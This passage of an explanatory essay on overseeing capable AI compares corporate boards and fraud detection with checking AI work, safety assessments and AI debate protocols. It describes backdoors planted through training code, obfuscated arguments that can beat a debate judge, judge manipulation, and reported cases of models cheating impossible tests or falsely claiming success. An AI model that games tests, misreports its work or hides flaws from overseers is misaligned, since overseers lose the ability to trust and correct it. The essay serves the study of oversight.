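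Management or the board revealed 64 of the 216 cases, or 30%. Most of these came with a change of managers or a financial crisis. Outsiders, a group in which Dyck and colleagues include ordinary employees, revealed the other 152:

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
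| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 13% |
| News media | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose official job is to catch false accounts, found only about a sixth of these cases. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm as saying that an audit attests to the accuracy of a company's statements based on information the company itself provides. Employees and industry regulators often come across fraud while doing other work. Journalists mattered more in the biggest cases, and the media's share rose to 24% when Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by its fines and settlements.

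The figures don't show that boards are bad at stopping fraud. The sample includes only cases that led to lawsuits, so it leaves out frauds that directors stopped early and frauds that nobody has discovered. The companies settled before any verdict, so some of the 216 may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

One of the cases is Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Fines and settlements came to $7.4 billion. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the chain of events that exposed the company, although the press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, the whistleblower.

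Enron's directors waived the company's rules on conflicts of interest so that its chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with Enron. A US Senate subcommittee concluded in 2002 that the board had seen many signs of questionable practices and ignored them. The directors maintained that managers had misled them, but the arrangement needed their approval and they gave it. More information would have helped only if the directors had been willing to act on it.

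### Boards with duties but little power

Cullen and Brennan (2017) studied boards in a much weaker position. They held 25 interviews with 21 directors of investment funds based in Ireland, then brought six of the directors together for a six-hour discussion.

An investment fund is typically a company with a board but no employees. A promoter, such as a large asset manager, designs the fund, picks its directors and usually supplies its investment manager. One director explained that the promoter decides outside the boardroom whether to merge or close a fund, then asks the board to ratify the decision. None of the directors described their role as control.

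Cullen and Brennan use these interviews to separate three activities. Monitoring means observing managers directly, control means also acting on what one sees, and oversight means watching from a distance and being able to act only through others. They conclude that fund boards can only oversee. But they call fund boards an extreme type, and note that an ordinary company board can question its chief executive and senior managers face to face. Manheim and Homewood therefore overgeneralize when they cite the study as showing that boards can't do all three.

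The interviews show how much an overseer can depend on the goodwill of the party it oversees. Fund boards worked well when the promoter wanted them to. One independent director felt reassured when the promoter's senior executives sat on the board, because the investment manager wouldn't fob those executives off with jargon. Alice, the imagined chief executive, is in a similar position, since she stays in control because her AI assistant wants her to understand. Fund investors can protect themselves without anyone's goodwill because they can withdraw their money at any time.

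### Why boards work as well as they do

Boards work as well as they do partly because they try to oversee only a small part of what managers do. Kourabas and Tsang (2025), in *The Board Monitoring Function*, list time, information and the make-up of the board as the usual limits on monitoring. A board that meets occasionally can study the few decisions that could ruin the company and leave the rest to managers whose interests are close enough to its own. Aghion and Tirole add that a principal who deals with the same agent repeatedly can build a reputation for stepping in only when it matters. The agent then still has a reason to work hard on everything else.

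Boards also benefit from people they don't employ or direct. Short sellers, reporters and regulators investigate companies for their own reasons, so a manager who wants to deceive the board for long has to deceive these outsiders too.

Money affects whether these people come forward. In the United States, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are especially common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. Successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average.

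Without such a reward, people who speak up usually lose more than they gain. In cases with a named employee, 82% of the whistleblowers alleged that they lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Auditors lost the client half the time when they exposed a fraud, compared with about 15% when somebody else exposed it.

Rules can change this somewhat. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. A law passed the same year gave employees new protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect.

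## Is it easier to check an AI's work than to do it?

An auditor can review a company's accounts in a few weeks, although the whole company took a year to produce them. Most hopes for supervising AI rest on the similar assumption that checking work takes much less time and skill than doing it. If that is true, people can supervise systems that are better at the work than they are.

### The case for easier checking

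In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now the leader of an alignment team at Anthropic, made a detailed case that checking is easier. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike wanted to build an AI that could do this research, so that people could judge its ideas instead of coming up with their own.

His evidence comes from many fields. Football fans can tell who is playing well without being able to play well themselves. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies spend far less time appraising employees' work than the employees spend doing it. Most computer scientists also believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that for a large class of problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't always find one quickly.

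The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet in an experiment where two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of papers, though, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree about 63% of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove that the committees were right, since they may share blind spots.

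Even if the reviews are good, there may be too few reviewers. At 12 hours of review for every 1,000 hours of writing, one reviewer can keep up with about 80 authors. If AI systems did the work of 8,000 researchers, checking it at the same rate would take nearly 100 full-time reviewers. So even if checking the work is far easier than doing it, the overseers may not be able to keep up.

In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observed that confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. The reviewer of the online shop's tax code may never spot the error in 3,000 lines. But if another AI reports a line and an order that the code charges wrongly, she can run that order to check. This only helps with errors that somebody reports, though, and after confirming those she still won't know how many others there are.

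Leike concedes that checking is sometimes harder than doing. It's easier to write your signature than to tell whether a scribble is yours, and much easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a file contains one. His more worrying exceptions involve flaws hidden on purpose. A malicious AI that writes training code could plant a backdoor in the resulting model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it, and one who suspects a trap can't simply run the code to see what happens. Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw.

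### The client who can't tell

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a comedy sketch about seven perpendicular red lines shows what usually happens when people hand over thinking they couldn't do themselves. He argues that the main obstacle is the client's ignorance, which remains however good the expert gets.

Wentworth even finds the sketch too optimistic, because its clients at least managed to hire a real expert. Someone who knows nothing about a field can't reliably tell its experts from charlatans or confident fools. He quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who asks how anyone without good taste could recognise a good designer. Labelers who rate an AI's answers have the same problem. Clients who can't recognise expertise also tend not to notice that they've failed, so they can't improve by trial and error.

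In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague with interpretability tools reports that the model is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that predicting likely text is different from assessing the plan. The example fits a pure text predictor better than a model trained to answer questions, and Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler.

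Wentworth later applied the argument to ordinary shopping. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) contrasts his views with those of the researcher Paul Christiano, who, as Wentworth reads him, thinks checking is generally easy. Wentworth believes that most things in his house are worse than they should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For instance, a desk and chair can keep your neck at a slightly awkward angle that hurts only hours later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a fault that doesn't affect sales.

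Several readers replied that Wentworth had changed the question. Leike and Christiano say that checking is easier than doing, which can be true even if checking is hard. Someone who overlooks a chair's faults can still judge a chair better than they could build one. Wentworth answered that a single property people can't easily check is enough to cause trouble if their survival depends on it.

I think both sides are right about different things.

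The comparison explains why delegating is usually worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the delegated work is safe. A bad chair causes a sore neck at worst, but Leike also gives a more serious example, nutritional supplements. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to check them, and many products lack the promised ingredients or contain unhealthy ones.

Leike also points out that if nobody could recognise good alignment research, human researchers would be stuck too, because whoever solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. A critical review beneath Wentworth's essay makes the same argument. It counters the claim that checking is hopeless, but is weaker against the claim that checking is unreliable, since a field can recognise some good ideas while also accepting plenty of bad ones.

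Wentworth recommends that the client learn more about the subject, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps. Better tools can also help. He retells a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps, until somebody attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. But whoever designs such a fix has to know which mistake people are making.

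### Checking without understanding

Checking is most reliable when a computer can do it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Mathematical proofs can also be easy to check if they are written in a formal language. A program called a proof assistant then accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, no matter how convincing the proof sounds. A convincing argument can strongly sway human readers, who accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years.

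For example, in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He announced it in a casual post, from which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole.

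The counterexample takes in three numbers and puts out three:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But a patient reader can confirm by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from that output which input it came from.

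Finding the map was harder. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains that the determinant of such a map could have terms up to degree 18, and all of them except the constant have to cancel. This gives about 1,300 equations to satisfy with at most 360 coefficients, 120 for each of the map's three polynomials. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

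Mathematicians knew that the counterexample was correct before they knew why it worked. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in an entry dated July 20, the day of the announcement. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen) explains which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them. Tao gives a more geometric account based on multiplying polynomials. A cubic polynomial that is the product of three different linear factors can be split into one linear factor and one quadratic in three ways, which is why three inputs can share an output. He still has no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step.

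An overseer could supervise a superhuman mathematician this way, as long as the formal statement matches the question people care about. Outside mathematics, getting that match right is often the hard part. A discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of an AI that offers a proof that a certain fridge is the best for you, given your long-term values. A computer could check the steps, but you would still have to decide whether the assumptions describe your values correctly.

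Software is somewhere in between. Wei notes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. But that doesn't show that the site keeps passwords safe from every possible attack. An overseer can reject code that is too complicated to judge and ask for a simpler version, but this only helps if one exists.

### Tasks without an answer key

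*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much of alignment research is impossible to check like this. Following Leike, it places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Fuzzy tasks don't, though people can judge some of them very well. For example, hardly anyone could define exactly what a bus looks like, but people can easily tell whether there's one in a photo. Hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy ones that people judge badly.

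One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about a more powerful model. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, scoring it on a benchmark and trying again. But they can't safely find out whether it would do serious harm by putting it in a position to do so, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal. However, Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, stresses in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

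Scientists have often made bad judgments and later corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. The mistake did little damage before an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting mistakes later, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

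Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to spot. The most important is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of one half and 10% of the other, or 100 errors. If training eliminates those 100, reviewers would catch only 18% of errors like the ones that remain. The agent now makes fewer errors, but a review that finds none is much weaker evidence that its work is correct.

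AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the filename could reveal to the model taking the test that it is being tested. A large volume of research also makes checking harder, because reviewers have to hurry and the evidence has more hidden connections. Those connections are more likely when the same model, or models with similar training, did all the work.

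The last reason is that people may be unable to follow an AI's argument. It could use concepts that humans don't have, or rely on patterns the AI learned from enormous amounts of data. A proof assistant could check that the conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise might be that a certain test really measures honesty, which a proof assistant can't verify.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for all this but don't directly compare AI and human research. They cite evidence that recent models misbehave when they can't do a task. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But testers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. A better test would use research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that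 researchers would know the right answer but the model wouldn't have seen it in training.

Developers could also train an AI on tasks that people can check and hope its skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, an AI that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But nobody could confirm that it had without being able to judge the new tests.

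### When AI writes the safety assessment

These problems all arise in a safety assessment, an overall judgement of how likely a model is to be safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, current AI agents help people estimate the probability that the next generation isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, the new agents then help assess their own successors.

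At first, people make most of the difficult judgements. They choose what to study and put the assessment together, while agents run experiments and monitor other models. Later, the agents invent the measurements, propose the research and write more of the assessment, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to a funding body's role in evaluating the results of a grant.

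This is the clearest case of the board's position. The overseers learn about the new model from AI-written reports, they can't repeat most of the work, and the agents choose much of what goes into them. A customer or an auditor might eventually notice a mistake in the shop's tax code, but with a safety assessment the overseers have to decide before they can see how the model behaves in the situations that matter most. It is as if a board had to appoint each chief executive based on a report by the previous one, so that a single bad appointment could corrupt every later report.

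The sceptical argument about boards depended on management's reports serving some purpose other than helping the board understand. AI agents' reports can also serve another purpose, even if the agents have no bad intentions. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents writing the assessment aren't scheming. Training that rewards approval is still enough to produce reports that persuade people more reliably than they inform them.

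Leike hopes for something more modest than perfect oversight, an AI that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. But there's no agreed way to tell when an AI meets that standard. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, alignment researchers said they had no test or checklist for it. Leike acknowledged in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models weren't really superhuman yet.

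### Five tests with one shared flaw

A safety assessment can also be badly wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose developers run five tests on a new model, and each test misses an unsafe model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose each test still misses 20% of the time overall, but there's a one-in-ten chance that all five share a flaw that makes them useless, such as a wrong theory of why AI agents behave as they do. The chance that all five miss an unsafe model is then about 10%, more than 300 times as high.

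To see why, let *s* be the chance of a shared flaw and *q* the chance that a test misses an unsafe model when there is no such flaw. The chance that all five miss is

$$s + (1-s)\,q^5, \quad \text{where} \quad q = \frac{0.2 - s}{1 - s}$$

This value of *q* keeps each test's overall miss rate at 20%. Suppose also that the developers start out thinking there's a 20% chance that the model is unsafe, and that a safe model always passes. The table gives the risk that remains after the model passes all five tests:

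| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that all five tests miss an unsafe model | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 1 in 12,500 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1 in 390 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 1 in 41 |

Passing just one test would lower the risk from 1 in 5 to 1 in 21. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the tests share a flaw, passing the other four as well would only halve the remaining risk. A hundred more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the chance that all of them miss the problem can't fall below 10%.

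Shared flaws can come from the agents, which may have the same training, from the biases of the people who review their work, or from assumptions common to a whole field. Bowkis and colleagues warn that which flaws are shared can change suddenly. Many studies might assume, correctly, that current models can't manipulate their own training. If the next model can, all of those studies become unreliable at once, and testing the methods on older models would not have revealed the problem.

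Safety engineers can map which pieces of evidence depend on each other, but only for the connections they know about. Breaking an assessment into smaller questions doesn't solve the problem either, since somebody still has to combine the answers. Overseers could instead ask an agent to pick the few studies that matter most. That would simplify the connections, but the overseers would depend on the agent's choice, like a board that reads only what management gives it.

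Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a small number of new studies that capture what the larger collection found, so that people would have far less to check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the better its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. But if a shared flaw made the original conclusions wrong, the new studies could score well by repeating the mistake.

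## Can debate between AI systems help a less able judge?

Confirming a bug is easier than finding one, so an overseer who can't find the errors in an AI's work would benefit from a second AI with a reason to look for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making two AI systems compete to convince a human judge who knows less than either of them. The judge is like a board listening to a chief executive and a finance director who want different things.

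### The rules of the game

The two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the one that gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the two recommendations would have overlooked the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection wouldn't have known about the expedited service. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change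 the judge's mind.

Alice and Bob never discuss the beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A full comparison would branch into many arguments, each with its own counterarguments, and a debate follows only one path through them. If both sides always choose their strongest reply, that path is evidence about the others. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess the moves in a game of Go can still get a good idea of which of two professionals is better by seeing who wins.

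The proposal is mainly a training method. Developers would have a model debate a copy of itself many times and adjust it towards whatever wins. After training, the model could answer questions without debating. The training makes the model more honest only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If lying is easier, it makes the model better at lying. They treat which is harder as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

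"AI Safety via Debate" first tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. Debate needs some evidence that can't be faked. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

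### From 3,000 lines to one version number

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate about a large code change. Applied to the online shop whose AI agent rewrote its sales tax code, it might go like this, with Alice as the agent and Bob as the reviewer:

1. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong tax for a particular order.
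2. Alice follows the order through the function step by step and argues that the tax is right.
3. Bob picks a single step, which calls a rounding function from an outside software library, and claims that the library doesn't round the way Alice thinks.
4. Alice quotes the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the shop's servers run a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

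The judge can look up the installed version without reading any of the 3,000 lines. If Bob is right, Alice's defence fails and the shop has probably found a bug. If Alice is right, the judge learns only that Bob's objection failed. This is good evidence that the rest of the code is sound only if Bob would have found a better objection had there been one.

### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues worked out in theory how far debate could extend the range of problems a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists often use polynomial time as a rough definition of practical computation.

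A judge limited to polynomial time can solve the problems in a class called P without help. If the judge only has to check a solution supplied by someone else, the class grows to NP. Letting an opponent respond to the solution extends the class again, and so does each further round. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

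Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. That range contains more than 10³⁰ numbers, too many for anyone to test. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 100 splits a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge therefore settles the question with about a hundred subtractions and one test.

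*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that a judge may need to look at very little of what the debaters write, which matters in practice because human time is expensive.

But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To point to the wrong half every time, Bob needs to know the right counts, which are very hard to compute. The theorem also assumes a judge who applies the rules perfectly and can't be charmed or confused. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve all of it.

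### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people argue over physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. They found ways to counter several tricks that debaters used. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. If the debater is an AI, the solution is to save a copy of it when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can ask the copy what it meant. They found no way to counter what they called obfuscated arguments.

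The trick is easiest to see in formal logic, where "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim, F, by claiming that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false. Bob knows that Alice has made a mistake but not where. Alice can defend each claim by splitting it in a similar way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false. A judge who checks one claim will almost certainly find that it's true.

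Prime numbers give a more concrete example. A quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. If Alice insists that the number is prime, she can split the range of possible factors into intervals and claim that each contains none. Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he can't say which without finding a factor, and that can be far harder than showing that one exists.

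Bob could tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't, and every step anyone checks seems fine. Barnes and Christiano found that in the honest physics arguments they examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side, which they considered unreasonable to ask.

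This problem doesn't affect the PSPACE theorem because a debater with unlimited computing power would always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. For example, a specialist may be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write out steps that a layperson could check.

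### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob (the estimator) states how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. More points are at stake as the debate gets closer to the human's verdict.

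Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can be certain that the argument fails and still give each step a 99% chance of being true. Any step Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. She therefore gains almost nothing by challenging him, and hiding the flaw no longer wins her the debate.

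The disadvantage is that Bob can use the same method against an honest Alice. If all 100 steps are true and her argument needs every one of them, a 1% doubt about each is enough to cast serious doubt on the conclusion, and she can show only that Bob was slightly wrong about one step. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

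$$P(\text{conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some modest number ρ. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. By contrast, if two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do, ρ is only 4.

An honest Alice must also be able to answer the smaller claims herself. If she can't, or if she can find only unstable arguments, she may lose despite being right. Even when the conditions fail, a dishonest Alice can't win on average against a Bob with somewhat more computing power. The computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of claims Alice makes at each step, so she can make only a few at a time. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

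In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 studies support a conclusion when in fact most don't. The more support she alleges, the more of her claims about individual studies must be false, and the easier it is to catch her. The last column assumes that she defends each study with 99 further claims in the same proportion, and each of those with 99 more:

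| Studies that Alice says support her | Fewest of these that must be false | Chance that a random pick is false | Chance of a false pick at all three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 1 in 162 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 1 in 17 |

At 66 studies, about 175 debates would give Bob a 95% chance of exposing Alice at least once, with a human judging one small claim in each debate. Checking everything would require judging 970,299 claims. At 50 studies the debates would be nearly useless, so the rules must make Alice lose if she relies on such a narrow majority.

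In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average, and only when Bob has adapted to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol for these problems can be fundamentally more efficient if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. To judge more delicate arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how people reach their judgements.

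Teaching models to play such a game is a separate problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The estimators didn't reliably get better at assigning probabilities, and the provers barely changed their behaviour. The smaller claims sometimes had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't think these results refute the theory, and their models may have been too weak for the task.

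### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

Many experiments give the debaters information the judge lacks. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes one such design, in which debaters argue about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge can't read the story but can trust the debaters' quotations, because the system verifies them. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback.

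Michael and colleagues used this design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). With people as the debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debate didn't help when GPT-4 played the debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues did get good results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without it. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges also did better when the models had been trained to debate.

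These results apply best to an overseer who lacks time, such as a manager whose AI agent has read ten thousand customer emails. They apply less well to an overseer who has all the evidence but can't follow it. A debater who quotes the right paragraph helps the judge by finding it, but the judge may not need help with the reasoning.

Verified quotations don't prevent manipulation either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use professional jargon, fallacies, extra length or another technique meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence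 interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the right person. The sample was too small to show which techniques worked.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which probably made the effect larger than in unselected debates. But training also selects for whatever sways a judge, over many more attempts.

### Debates in which the judge can see everything

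Debate is less likely to help when the judge already has all the evidence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate with AI judges on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer the question alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic was the same model as the proposer. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The table gives the change in a score out of 100 that counts correct and incorrect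 solutions equally, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

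The successful judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Their critics were better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. A judge can benefit from debate about work it mostly can't do. Gemini 3 Flash did, although it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, against 62.5% for its debater.

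With only five pairs, the explanation is still tentative. In their later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues report that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. If so, it would not help the overseers who need it most. They also found that letting the debaters answer each other made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, so the method needs less computation but is also less like a debate.

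People may respond to debate differently from AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no text hidden from the participants but knew far more than they did about the topics. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

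The improvement is statistically significant but modest, since guessing would be right half the time. Participants in the debate condition also started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised their score too. Small groups did better, reaching 65.3% when they voted after reading the debate, with votes weighted by confidence.

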